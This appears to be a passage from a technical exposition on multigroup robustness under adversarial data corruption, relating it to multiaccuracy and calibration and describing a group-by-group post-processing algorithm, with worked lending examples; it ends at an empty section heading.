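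dist_C(S, S′) = (1/n)·|pos_C(S) − pos_C(S′)| + (1/n)·Σ |μ(x) − μ′(x)|, summed over all x in C.

A deterministic learner A is (𝒞, n, ε, δ)-multigroup robust if, for every distribution D_X of inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent draws x₁, …, xₙ from D_X. For all labels y₁, …, yₙ in {0, 1}, every dataset S′ of any size m, and every group C in 𝒞, the predictors p = A(S) and p′ = A(S′) satisfy

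|E[(p(x) − p′(x))·1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ dist_C(S, S′) + ε.

Here S is the dataset of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the average is over a new input x from D_X, and 1(x ∈ C) is 1 if x belongs to C and 0 otherwise. (The printed definition has a misprint in the count for S′, where it tests whether xⱼ lies in C instead of x′ⱼ. The proofs use x′ⱼ.)

The only randomness in the definition is the draw of the clean features. Once they are drawn, the bound must hold for every labelling and every corrupted dataset at once, so the adversary may see all of S before choosing S′. The clean labels don't have to follow any distribution, or even be correct. The definition compares two outputs of the same learner and does not require either to be accurate.

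The definition also has no corruption rate η. As Hu and colleagues explain, a cap on the fraction of corrupted data cannot distinguish corruption concentrated in one group from corruption spread over the population. They instead let the adversary corrupt any amount of data, and the bound grows with the amount of corruption. The bound becomes vacuous for a group once dist_C reaches the group's share of the population, because the left side cannot exceed that share.

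A learner can achieve the property by making its predictions for each group's records add up to the number of positive labels in that group. The two terms of dist_C follow from this method. The first measures how much an adversary has changed the number of positive labels. The second accounts for the change in which records the learner sums its predictions over. Each prediction lies between 0 and 1, so inserting or deleting one record changes the sum by at most 1.

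### What each edit costs

Suppose 100 of the lender's n = 1,000 records come from one district, which also has 10% of all applicants. The last column of the table shows dist_C divided by 10%, which is the largest average change for an applicant from the district, leaving out the slack ε.

| Edit | Label term | Feature term | dist_C | Average change per member, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip ten of the district's labels from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
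| Flip ten labels each way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete ten positives | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Delete ten negatives | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Replace ten positives with ten negatives that have new features | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Any edit outside the district | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row applies even if an adversary rewrites all 900 records from other districts. A group is a set of possible inputs, so the recorded features determine who belongs to it. If the adversary changes the district on a record, the edit counts as a deletion in the old district and an insertion in the new one. When groups overlap, an edit counts in every group that contains the record. Flipping the label of a teacher from the district adds at most 0.001 to the distance for each of the groups "teachers", "the district" and "teachers in the district", and nothing to the distance for drivers.

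A flip adds half as much to this distance as deleting a positive does, whereas the symmetric difference over labelled examples counts a flip as two edits and a deletion as one.

Deleting a positive also adds twice as much to the bound as deleting a negative. This is a quirk of the formula, because swapping the names of the two labels would reverse the difference without changing the problem. If a learner treats both labels alike, the bound also holds with negatives counted in place of positives. For such a learner, deleting ten positives or ten negatives moves the left side by at most 0.01 plus the slack.

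### What an average can hide

The first term is zero for ten flips each way because it measures only the net change in labels. Suppose 50 of the district's borrowers have an income of 60 and all repaid, while the other 50 have an income of 40 and all defaulted. If an adversary flips all 100 labels, the number of positives stays at 50, so dist_C is 0. The learner may then predict default at 60 and repayment at 40, which is wrong for every borrower in the district, but the average prediction is still 0.5 and the bound holds.

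Individual predictions can also change when nobody edits the district's records. Corruption elsewhere could cause the lender to approve a different half of the district's applicants, which would leave the average prediction unchanged.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a similar weakness in a stricter condition called calibration. Calibration requires that, among group members who receive a given prediction, the average true probability be close to that prediction. A bank can satisfy this by giving everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying, which harms the members who are much more likely to repay.

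Their remedy is to include many overlapping subgroups, which also helps here. If the collection 𝒞 also contains the district's borrowers with an income of 60, the adversary's flips reduce the number of positives in that subgroup from 50 to 0. The subgroup's distance is then 0.05, equal to its share of the population, so the bound no longer suggests that the subgroup is safe.

The bound also allows large changes in the lender's decisions. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.5. If the prediction for everyone in the district falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the left side of the bound changes by 10% × 0.02 = 0.002, but the lender now refuses everyone in the district it would have approved. A slack of ε = 0.002 permits this even with no edits inside the district. Hu and colleagues discuss an extension of their method that would support choosing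 actions for many loss functions, but they leave open whether those actions would be multigroup robust.

### Small groups

The bound is not conditional on membership. Its left side averages over the whole population and counts everyone outside C as zero. If the group makes up a share γ of the population, then

|average change in prediction within C| ≤ (dist_C(S, S′) + ε)/γ.

Dividing by γ makes the part of the bound that depends on corruption equal the fraction of the group's own labels that the adversary flipped. A group with share γ has about γn records, so k flips in one direction contribute k/(γn). In the district, ten flips out of 100 allow an average change of 0.1. In a group with ten records, the same ten flips allow an average change of 1, which is sensible because the adversary has flipped every label in the group.

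The slack is a bigger problem for small groups because it doesn't shrink with the group. With ε = 0.01, the bound limits the change for an untouched group to 0.02 if the group is half of the population, 0.1 if it is a tenth, and 1 if it is a hundredth, which is no guarantee at all. To limit the average change to 0.05 in a group of 1%, the learner needs ε = 0.0005.

The same effect made one group unsuitable for Hu and colleagues' experiments. In their Louisiana income data, 2% of people are Asian. Their error measure divides by the size of the whole test set, so this group's error could not exceed 0.02 even if every prediction were as wrong as possible. They therefore reported later results for four larger groups.

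Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead state average accuracy conditional on group membership, so a group's average prediction must be within α of its true average. Their results apply to groups that make up at least a fixed share γ of the population. The same bound holds for all of these groups, but smaller groups have no guarantee.

Work on multi-group learning with clean data indicates how much extra data a conditional guarantee can require. Multi-group learning seeks a single predictor that does nearly as well on each group as the best rule in a class does on that group. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) bounds the excess error weighted by the group's probability, so a bound of ε again becomes ε/γ within a group of share γ. Reducing the excess error to ε within every such group then multiplies the number of examples by 1/γ², or 10,000 for groups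 of 1%. When each person belongs to a limited number of groups and the learner can list them, a different algorithm reduces the factor to 1/γ, or 100, which is also the factor ERM needs to learn a single group of that size.

Guarantees can also adapt to each group's size. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a predictor whose excess error on a group shrinks as the inverse square root of the group's expected number of examples. A group that makes up 1% of the population is then allowed about ten times the error allowed for the whole population, compared with 100 times under a uniform slack. The definition of multigroup robustness uses one ε for all groups, so it does not reflect the tighter guarantee that such a predictor gives small groups.

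### When the adversary changes the source

Hu and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the adversary can change the distribution of the data but not the sample itself. A learner is (𝒞, n, ε, δ)-multigroup robust to distribution shift if the following holds for any two distributions D and D′ over labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over S and S′, which contain n independent draws from D and D′ respectively, every group C in 𝒞 satisfies

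|E[(p(x) − p′(x))·1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ |Pr_D[y = 1, x ∈ C] − Pr_D′[y = 1, x ∈ C]| + Δ_C(D_X, D′_X) + ε.

As before, p = A(S), p′ = A(S′), and the average on the left is over inputs from the clean distribution D_X. The last distance compares the inputs alone:

Δ_C(D_X, D′_X) = Σ |D_X(x) − D′_X(x)|, summed over all x in C.

Both terms have the same roles as before, but the adversary must choose D′ without seeing the sample. The probability is also taken after D′ is fixed, so the guarantee may fail on a different set of samples for each D′. In the stronger definition, a single draw of features has to work against every S′.

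When the distance is measured with probabilities instead of counts, corruption outside a group can increase the group's distance by diluting it, because the probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1. Suppose an adversary adds 1,000 invented records from other districts to the lender's file of 1,000. The original district's records are unchanged, and dist_C is 0 because it divides the counts from both datasets by n, not by the new size of the file. Now suppose the adversary corrupts the source in the same way, so that half of all incoming records are invented ones from other districts. The original district's share falls from 10% to 5%. If half of its borrowers repay, the probability of drawing a repaid loan from the district falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the bound is 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075 plus the slack. That is three-quarters of the largest change possible for a group of 10%, although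 every record from the district is still genuine.

Hu and colleagues compare this measure with an earlier one by Shai Ben-David and others, which also separates changes in labels from changes in inputs. The earlier measure covers the whole population instead of each group, and opposite label changes do not cancel in it, so it is never smaller than the new one.

### Constant predictors and separate models

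A lender that refuses every applicant, whatever its records contain, is multigroup robust. Its two predictors p and p′ are always the same, so the left side of the bound is 0 for every group. Robustness is therefore useful only when the learner must also be accurate. Hu and colleagues also require the learner to do at least as well as the best predictor in some benchmark set, up to a small error.

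Hu and colleagues mention training a separate model on each group's records as a simple solution when the groups are few and don't overlap. But this satisfies their bound only if each model's predictions change gradually with edits inside its own group. Suppose the district has 51 repaid loans and 49 defaults, and its model uses ERM to choose between approving and refusing everyone. Flipping two repaid loans to defaults reverses the choice and changes the left side of the bound by 0.1, while dist_C is 0.002. A model that predicts the district's share of repaid loans would move from 0.51 to 0.49, which stays within the bound.

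Training a separate model for each group becomes impractical when groups overlap. If each group is defined by setting each of 20 yes-or-no attributes to yes, no or either, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, groups. Each person belongs to about a million of them, and the models for those groups may give different predictions for that person. Okoroafor gives the example of patient groups described by all small decision trees over the patients' features. There are typically too many such groups to list.

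Alternatively, one can divide the population into regions whose members belong to exactly the same groups, and train one model per region. The regions do not overlap, but they can be very small even when all the groups are large. Sun and colleagues prove this with a population of many equally likely regions, where each group contains all regions but one.

Suppose a version of the example has 100 regions, 55% of people repay in each, and the lender has 10,000 records. Each region has about 100 records, so chance alone gives roughly one region in six the wrong majority. A single majority over the whole file would almost never be wrong, and each group has about 9,900 records to learn from. In Sun and colleagues' construction, the excess error of the region-by-region method grows with the square root of the number of groups, which is 10 for 100 groups. The predictor they analyse combines rules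 from all the groups a person belongs to, and its error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 2 here.

### Worst-group accuracy is a different goal

Researchers also use "subgroup robustness" to mean high worst-group accuracy. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measure a trained model's accuracy on each group and take the lowest. Worst-group accuracy describes one model, whereas multigroup robustness compares the models trained on two datasets and relates the change in each group to the edits made in that group. The lender that refuses everyone is multigroup robust, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% if every member of some group repays.

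Training for the worst group can even increase a corrupted group's influence on the other groups. Group-DRO, a standard method of this kind, trains at each step on the group with the highest loss. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested it on artificial data with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping 20% of the labels (about 90) in one of the larger groups. The linear classifier could not fit the false labels, so that group's loss stayed the highest and Group-DRO trained on it alone, ignoring the clean data in the other two. The paper's alternative trains on whichever group most reduces the average loss over all groups. It lowered the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25.

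A good worst-group score does not rule out successful poisoning. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used Just Train Twice on celebrity photographs that contained a backdoor. When the method gave extra weight to the poison, worst-group accuracy was 79.3% and the backdoor worked on 97.7% of test images. When they prevented this, accuracy was almost the same, at 79.2%, but the backdoor worked on only 0.3%. In their subpopulation attack on bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was lower with the extra weight on the poison, at 61.6% compared with 82.3% without it.

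## Multiaccuracy as the condition for multigroup robustness

Multiaccuracy, a property from research on algorithmic fairness, requires a predictor's average prediction to match the average outcome in every group. Hu and colleagues prove that a learner is multigroup robust if it achieves multiaccuracy on every dataset it receives and can output only a limited set of predictors. They also prove that a multigroup robust learner must be at least approximately multiaccurate if it gets the overall average right.

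### Accuracy on average in every group

A predictor p is (𝒞, ε)-multiaccurate on a distribution D if every group C in 𝒞 satisfies

|E[(y − p(x))·1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ ε,

where the average is over (x, y) drawn from D. In a group that makes up a share γ of the population, the average prediction is then within ε/γ of the average label.

The idea goes back to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use a more general version that replaces groups with test functions c(x) between −1 and 1 and requires E[c(x)·(p(x) − y)] ≤ ε for every test. A group C corresponds to two tests, 1(x ∈ C) and its negative, which limit the bias in both directions.

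Groups may overlap. Suppose a lender has records of 60 borrowers who are teachers, live in a certain district, or both.

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers outside the district | 20 | 18 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Teachers in the district | 20 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Others in the district | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Of the 40 teachers, 24 repaid, and A's predictions for them add up to 20 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.5 = 24. Of the 40 borrowers in the district, 16 repaid, and A's predictions for them add up to 20 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.3 = 16. So A is multiaccurate for both groups, although it is wrong about all three kinds of borrower. If 𝒞 also contains the teachers in the district, the predictions for them must average 0.3. The averages in the other two rows must then be 0.9 and 0.5, as they are for B.

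Multiaccuracy thus becomes stricter as 𝒞 grows. Kim and colleagues point out that requiring it for every possible test would mean learning all the labels exactly, which is impossible from a small sample. But one suitable test can limit the errors within a group. Suppose the group makes up at least a share γ of the population, and some test is zero outside the group and close to the label (coded as ±1) inside it, with an average gap of τ over the population. Kim and colleagues prove that rounding a multiaccurate predictor to 0 or 1 then gives an error of at most 2(ε + τ)/γ in the group. With ε = τ = 0.002 and γ = 10%, the bound is 8%.

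Calibration instead requires each prediction to match the average outcome among the people who receive it. Predictor A is not calibrated, since 90% of the borrowers with a prediction of 0.7 repaid. A predictor can also be multiaccurate and calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated within a group. Suppose half of all applicants live in the district, and the lender predicts 60% for half of the applicants in each place and 40% for the rest. The true repayment rates for these predictions are 80% and 20%, respectively, in the district, and 40% and 60% elsewhere. Each prediction is right on average over the whole population, and the district's mean prediction of 50% matches its mean repayment rate. Within the district, both predictions are off by 20 points. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in 𝒞.

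*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) compares how many calls to a subroutine are needed for multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The subroutine is assumed to find a rule with correlation at least β with the labels whenever some rule in the class has correlation at least τ. (A rule with correlation α is right on a share (1 + α)/2 of the examples.) About 1/β² calls are enough for multiaccuracy with error τ, with or without overall calibration, while multicalibration takes about 1/(τ²β⁴). For τ = β = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100 calls for multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration. Multigroup robustness needs only multiaccuracy, although Hu and colleagues note that their results extend to multicalibration with some changes.

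### Why matching averages limits the damage

Hu and colleagues use multiaccuracy against an adversary by requiring it on the training set. A learner is empirically multiaccurate if, for every training set it could receive, the sum of its predictions over each group's records differs from the group's number of positive labels by at most ε₁ times the size of the training set. This includes corrupted training sets, so the learner must match the label counts just as closely when some labels are false.

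Let p be the predictor the learner produces from the clean dataset S, and let p′ be the predictor it produces from the corrupted dataset S′. Four comparisons connect the sum of p over the group's clean records to the sum of p′ over the same records.

1. On the records of S in C, the predictions of p add up to pos_C(S), to within ε₁n.
2. The edits change the number of positive labels in C from pos_C(S) to pos_C(S′).
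3. On the records of S′ in C, the predictions of p′ add up to pos_C(S′), to within ε₁m.
4. Evaluating p′ on the records of S instead of S′ changes its sum by at most 1 for each inserted or deleted record in C, because every prediction lies between 0 and 1.

Adding the four gaps and dividing by n gives

|(1/n)·Σ (p(x) − p′(x))|, summed over the records of S in C, ≤ dist_C(S, S′) + (1 + m/n)·ε₁.

Suppose a district has 100 of the lender's 1,000 records, 60 of them repaid, and the learner's average prediction for the district exactly matches the repayment rate in its training data. If the adversary edits only records from other districts, the predictions for these 100 borrowers add up to 60 before and after. If the adversary inserts ten invented defaulters in the district, the predictions for its 110 records still add up to 60. Predictions for the invented records account for between 0 and 10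 of that total, which leaves between 50 and 60 for the genuine ones. So the average prediction for the genuine borrowers falls by at most 0.1, which is what dist_C allows.

Corruption outside the group can increase the error permitted within it through the term (m/n)·ε₁. With ε₁ = 1%, the learner may be off by ten records in a file of 1,000. If the adversary adds 9,000 records from other districts, the permitted error grows to 100 records, as many as the original district has. The definition of multigroup robustness allows the same slack however large the corrupted dataset is, so the theorem guarantees it only if m/n is bounded or the match is exact.

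Some ordinary methods match averages exactly. Casacuberta and colleagues note that minimising squared error over a class of functions, or fitting a generalised linear model, yields a multiaccurate predictor. For example, if logistic regression has a feature for each group that is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, training adjusts that feature's weight until no change lowers the loss, which happens when the sum of p(x) − y over the group's records is zero. A penalty on large weights would prevent an exact match. Each group also needs its own feature. A model with one feature for teachers and one for the district matches both averages, but it can still be wrong on average about teachers in the district.

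### From the training set to new applicants

The bound so far covers only borrowers in S, but multigroup robustness concerns new applicants. A learner can match every average on file and still predict badly for new applicants. Suppose it predicts the recorded outcome for anyone whose features match a record on file, averaging if several records match, and the file's majority outcome for everyone else. This learner is empirically multiaccurate for every possible group. But if the lender records many features, almost no new applicants match a record. If the two outcomes are also almost equally common on file, flipping one label in one district can reverse the predictions for new applicants in every other district.

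Uniform convergence excludes learners like this. Let 𝒫 be the set of all predictors that the learner can output. With probability at least 1 − δ over n clean examples, every p in 𝒫 and every C in 𝒞 must satisfy

|(1/n)·Σ p(xᵢ)·1(xᵢ ∈ C) − E[p(x)·1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ ε₂,

and the same must hold with the label in place of the prediction. The main theorem of Hu and colleagues combines this with the bound on the training set. If the learner is empirically multiaccurate with error ε₁, it is multigroup robust with slack

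(1 + m/n)·ε₁ + 2ε₂.

On clean data, its predictions are also multiaccurate for the population, with error at most ε₁ + 2ε₂.

The factor 2 appears because the proof uses uniform convergence once for p and once for p′. Uniform convergence applies to p′ even though the learner trained it on data S′ that an adversary chose after seeing S. The proof compares the average of p′ on the clean records S with its average over the population, so S′ need not resemble a sample from any distribution. The set 𝒫 does not depend on the data, so the adversary can influence only which member of 𝒫 the learner outputs. If every member has about the same average on S as over the population, then p′ does too.

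The robustness proof uses only the convergence of the predictions, so the clean labels can be arbitrary. Convergence of the labels is needed only to show that the predictor is accurate on clean data.

For a finite 𝒫, the amount of data needed follows from standard bounds. The probability that a given predictor's average on a given group is off by more than ε₂ is at most 2e^(−2nε₂²). With 1,000 groups and a million possible predictors, about 122,000 records are enough for ε₂ = 1% and δ = 5%. With a trillion possible predictors, the number rises only to about 191,000.

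Accuracy on small groups requires far more records. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 1% and m = n, the total slack is 0.04, or 40 percentage points in a district with 10% of applicants. Lowering this to 5 points requires ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.125%, which by the same calculation takes about 7.8 million records for a million predictors. Uniform convergence fails for a neural network that can memorise any labelling of its training set, in the same way as for the learner that repeats the file.

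Uniform convergence is not needed against a weaker adversary who can change the distribution the data is drawn from but not the sample itself. Each training set then consists of independent draws from some distribution, so an ordinary multiaccurate learner's guarantee holds for both distributions. The four comparisons use population averages instead of sums over records. Hu and colleagues conclude that any learner that is multiaccurate with error ε and failure probability δ is multigroup robust to distribution shift with parameters 2ε and 2δ.

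### Why a robust learner has to match averages

A lender that refuses everyone is multigroup robust without being multiaccurate, so the converse needs an extra assumption. Hu and colleagues assume that the learner gets the overall average approximately right, meaning that for every distribution D, a predictor trained on n clean examples satisfies |E[y − p(x)]| ≤ ε₂ with high probability, where ε₂ now stands for this error. They also assume uniform convergence with error ε₃, and that 𝒫 contains the predictor that always outputs 1.

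The proof compares the true file with two extreme ones. Suppose the district with 100 of the 1,000 records, 60 of them repaid, has 10% of all applicants. The argument below ignores all slack.

1. Relabel every record in the file as a default. The overall average prediction must now be 0, and no prediction can be negative, so the predictions in the district are 0 as well.
2. Restore the true labels. This flips 60 of the district's labels, so robustness lets the district's contribution to the overall average rise to at most 60/1,000 = 0.06.
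3. Relabel every record as a repayment. All predictions must now be 1, and the district contributes 0.10.
4. Restore the true labels again. This flips 40 of the district's labels, so the contribution falls by at most 0.04, to no less than 0.06.

The district's contribution is therefore exactly 0.06, and the average prediction for the district is 60%, the share that repaid. When slack is included, the learner is multiaccurate with error at most ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε₃, where ε₁ is the slack in its robustness.

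The extra assumption is far weaker than multiaccuracy because it places no requirement on any particular group. The proof uses even less than the full assumption, applying it only to the two files in which all labels are the same. Any learner that predicts default after seeing only defaults, and repayment after seeing only repayments, meets this requirement. One example is ERM over "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". It gets the overall average badly wrong when 51% repay, so the same argument shows that it cannot be multigroup robust.

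The two extreme datasets have the same features as the true one, so even a learner that only has to withstand label flips must match group averages. The proof works for any labels on the clean features, even incorrect ones, which is slightly more than the theorem claims. For an adversary who only flips labels, the two theorems describe nearly the same learners. The learners they describe differ more when the adversary can insert and delete records, because the first theorem requires a match on every possible dataset, while the converse does not cover datasets with very different features.

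The argument depends on there being no cap on the corruption. If a learner had to be robust only to changes of up to ten labels, getting from the all-default file to the true one would take at least six steps for the district alone. Each step would add slack and weaken the conclusion.

### Groups the learner cannot identify

A learner needs data on who belongs to a group to match the group's average, but privacy rules or gaps in the records often make that data unavailable. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study predictors when membership is known only through a proxy, such as a model that predicts it from other features. If the proxy misclassifies a share e of the population and the predictor has mean squared error M, the predictor's bias on the true group is at most its bias on the proxy group plus the smaller of e and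 √(M·e).

A similar bound holds for robustness. Two predictions for the same person differ by at most 1, so replacing the true group with the proxy changes the left side of the robustness bound by at most e. With e = 4%, a group's average prediction can shift by up to 8 extra percentage points if the group makes up half of the population, and by up to 40 if it makes up 10%.

### Multiaccuracy and optimal error under label noise

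Blanc arrived at multiaccuracy from the different question of how low an overall error a learner can guarantee. Here the tests are the rules c in the hypothesis class, and labels are coded as +1 and −1. As before, g_h(x) is the average prediction of a randomised hypothesis h at x.

The probability that h disagrees with c is E[(1 − c(x)·g_h(x))/2], and the probability that the received labels disagree with c is E[(1 − c(x)·y)/2]. Subtracting the second from the first gives

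Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] − Pr[y ≠ c(x)] = ½·E[c(x)·(y − g_h(x))].

The right side is at most ε for every c exactly when h is multiaccurate with error 2ε. If c is the true rule and an agnostic adversary corrupted a fraction η of the labels, then Pr[y ≠ c(x)] is at most η, so h's error is at most η + ε. Multiaccuracy is therefore equivalent to optimal error against every rule that could be the true one.

In the earlier example, 20% of applicants have an income of 60, and half of their labels are false. The cut-offs 55 and 65 each disagree with 10% of the labels. A coin toss at 60 has g_h = 0, which equals the average label there. It is therefore multiaccurate, which explains its optimal error of 10%. Always predicting repayment at 60 has g_h = 1. The test for the cut-off 65 then gives 0.2, and the error against that cut-off is 10% + 0.2/2 = 20%.

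Casacuberta and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion about multiaccuracy. They construct a multiaccurate predictor whose predictions cannot be converted into decisions that do better than guessing, even though some rule in the class has correlation 1/2 with the labels, which means it is right 75% of the time. The predictor fails because the people who receive any given prediction are split evenly between the two labels.

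Both conclusions are correct because they are about error relative to different things. In a simple example, there are four equally large branches, the labels show defaults only in the fourth, and the class contains only "everyone repays" and "everyone defaults". A predictor that marks only the third branch as defaulting matches the overall average, so it is multiaccurate. It disagrees with "everyone repays" on 25% of applicants, as the labels do. If "everyone repays" is the truth and the fourth branch's labels are false, this 25% error is the optimal η. But if the labels are correct, the predictor is wrong about both the third and fourth branches, which is half of all applicants.

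In general, h disagrees with c on at most a share η of the examples, and c disagrees with the labels on a share η, so h disagrees with the labels on at most 2η. Casacuberta and colleagues prove this bound in terms of correlation. If some rule in the class reaches α, a multiaccurate predictor reaches at least 2α − 1, which is useful only when α is above 1/2. They also show that if the predictor is calibrated overall as well, rounding it to the more likely label gives a correlation nearly as high as that of the best rule in the class.

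### Calibration when the adversary can replace records

Calibration has a similar role under malicious and nasty noise, where the adversary can change features as well as labels. Blanc's loss for malicious noise includes the product of the hypothesis's prediction and the label, which multiaccuracy alone doesn't control. Let q be a predictor with values between −1 and 1 that is calibrated and multiaccurate on the corrupted file, each with error at most τ. Let h have the average prediction g_h(x) = g(q(x)), where g is the voting curve from Blanc's malicious-noise learner. The loss then splits into three averages over the file:

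ℓ(c, h) = E[2q(x)·c(x) − g_h(x)·(q(x) + c(x))] + 2·E[c(x)·(y − q(x))] + E[g_h(x)·(q(x) − y)].

The choice of g keeps the first term at or below zero, and multiaccuracy limits the second to 2τ. The third is at most τ because g_h is constant among records with the same value of q, and calibration ensures that their labels average nearly q. The loss is therefore at most 3τ. A small loss guarantees nearly optimal error under malicious noise, and also under nasty noise when the learner doesn't know the distribution of inputs.

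If two-thirds of the records at income 60 show repayment, a calibrated predictor that treats them separately gives a repayment probability of 67%. Blanc's curve raises this to about 80%, above the 75% that can be needed under malicious noise. The adjustment uses only the prediction, so a developer could apply it to an existing calibrated multiaccurate predictor without retraining. But Blanc calls this approach "overkill", because it needs more examples and more calls to the ERM oracle than a learner built for the one loss.

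### Group averages and overall error

Hu and colleagues and Blanc both have the learner match certain averages in the corrupted file, which an adversary can change only by editing records. Hu and colleagues match the averages of groups, which limits how far each group's mean prediction moves between S and S′. This guarantee requires no true rule and allows the original labels to be wrong, but it does not limit the number of errors. Blanc matches averages against the rules in a class. This limits the overall error only if the true rule belongs to the class, and all the remaining errors may fall on one group.

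A learner can combine the two by using the products c(x)·1(x ∈ C) as tests, for every rule c and every group C. Restricting Blanc's calculation to the group then gives

Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x) and x ∈ C] ≤ Pr[y ≠ c(x) and x ∈ C] + ε.

If c is the true rule and the adversary only flips labels, the group's share of the errors is at most its share of the false labels, plus ε. When all the flipped labels belong to teachers, errors on drivers add at most ε to the total error. Because the drivers' records stay correct, uniform convergence gives the same limit when the adversary inserts, deletes or replaces records outside the group, except that the slack grows with m/n.

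The combination takes more computation because the learner has to run ERM on each group's records to search for the worst rule within that group.

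## A post-processing algorithm and its tests on census data

A learner is multigroup robust if its average prediction for every group matches that group's average label in whatever training data it receives, and if it can output only a limited set of predictors. Hu and colleagues give an algorithm that adds multigroup robustness to an existing model. It trains the model as usual and then corrects the predictions one group at a time.

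### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm takes a learner A, a list 𝒞 of groups and a tolerance ε. For each group, it sums the prediction minus the label over the group's records and divides by m, the number of records in the whole file. If this error is larger than ε in either direction, the algorithm shifts the prediction for every member of the group by ε to reduce the error, then clips predictions to the range from 0 to 1. It repeats this until no group's error exceeds ε.

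```
p ← A(file)
while some group C in 𝒞 has |e| > ε,
      where e = (1/m) · sum of (p(x) − y) over the records in C:
    for every possible input x in C:
        if e > 0:  p(x) ← max(0, p(x) − ε)
        if e < 0:  p(x) ← min(1, p(x) + ε)
return p
```

The shift applies to everyone in the group, including people not in the dataset. The finished predictor therefore consists of the original model and a list of corrections to apply in order.

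This example adds 40 borrowers who are neither teachers nor district residents to the 60 in the earlier table. Of these 40, 16 repaid, which brings the total to 50 of 100. The lender's model predicts this overall share, 0.5, for every borrower. The groups are the 40 teachers, of whom 24 repaid, and the 40 district residents, of whom 16 repaid. Their errors are −0.04 and 0.04, both within ε = 0.06, so the algorithm changes nothing.

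Now an adversary relabels 20 defaults as repayments, all among the 40 borrowers who belong to neither group. The overall share of repayments rises to 0.7, and so does the prediction for everyone. The algorithm makes three corrections, all to the predictions for the district.

| Corrections made | Prediction in the district | District's error | Teachers' error | Mean squared error on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
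| 0 | 0.70 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.180 |

The attack would have raised the district's average prediction from 0.50 to 0.70, but after the corrections it is 0.52. The teachers' average is 0.61, because half of them live in the district and the other half keep the prediction of 0.70. For these borrowers, the theoretical limit on the change in a group's average is 2ε/0.4, or 30 percentage points, and both groups' averages changed by less than that. The 40 borrowers outside both groups keep the inflated prediction because the algorithm never checks them.

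### Why the corrections come to an end

Each correction lowers the mean squared error on the file by at least ε². Suppose a group's error e is above ε, so the algorithm lowers its predictions. For one record in the group, the squared error falls by

(p − y)² − (p − ε − y)² = 2ε(p − y) − ε².

Adding this up over the group's records and dividing by m gives a total reduction of

2ε·e − ε² · (share of the file in the group).

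The first term is more than 2ε² because e is above ε, and the second is at most ε² because the share is at most 1, so the reduction is more than ε². Moving a prediction back into the range from 0 to 1 only brings it closer to the label, which is 0 or 1. The same calculation covers groups whose predictions are too low.

Mean squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, so the algorithm makes at most 1/ε² corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.1 and 400 for ε = 0.05. Correcting one group can increase the error of an overlapping group, but the algorithm cannot cycle, because every correction lowers the mean squared error. It usually makes fewer corrections than the limit. In the example, the starting squared error of 0.21 allows at most 58 corrections, and the algorithm needed three.

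The fall in squared error is measured against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Hu and colleagues show that, on clean data and given enough examples, post-processing raises the squared error on the population by at most 2ε with high probability. This bound is weak at ε = 0.1, where it allows a rise of 0.2, because predicting 0.5 for everyone has a squared error of only 0.25.

### Why the algorithm reuses its data

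In an earlier algorithm of this kind, by Kim and colleagues, an auditor (a simple learning algorithm such as ridge regression or a decision tree) searches a fresh sample in every round for a part of the population where the predictions are wrong. Fresh samples protect against overfitting, since an auditor that keeps searching the same records will eventually find patterns that are due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse data across rounds, but they use techniques from differential privacy to keep the results valid for new data.

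Using a fresh batch of records for each correction doesn't work well against an adversary who edits the file. The robustness proof requires the final predictor to match each group's average over the entire corrupted file, but a learner that uses batches checks each correction on only one of them. With honest data, a match on one batch suggests a match on the others, because all the batches come from the same distribution. That inference fails here because an adversary can put all the false records in one batch. The batches would also be small: dividing 20,667 records among up to 100 corrections gives about 207 per batch, and a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about four records in each.

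Hu and colleagues therefore check every correction on the whole file and limit overfitting by capping the number of predictors the algorithm can output. They compare this change to an earlier one in boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one. The original 1990 method was analogous to taking new data in each round, while AdaBoost, published in 1997, reuses the same examples.

Sometimes the model's training data is no longer available, and a developer has to post-process with a separate dataset. The guarantee then depends on the number of edits to that dataset. If the separate dataset is clean, the same proof limits the change in each group's average no matter how badly an adversary corrupted the original training data, as long as the set of possible starting models is fixed in advance.

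### How many records the guarantee needs

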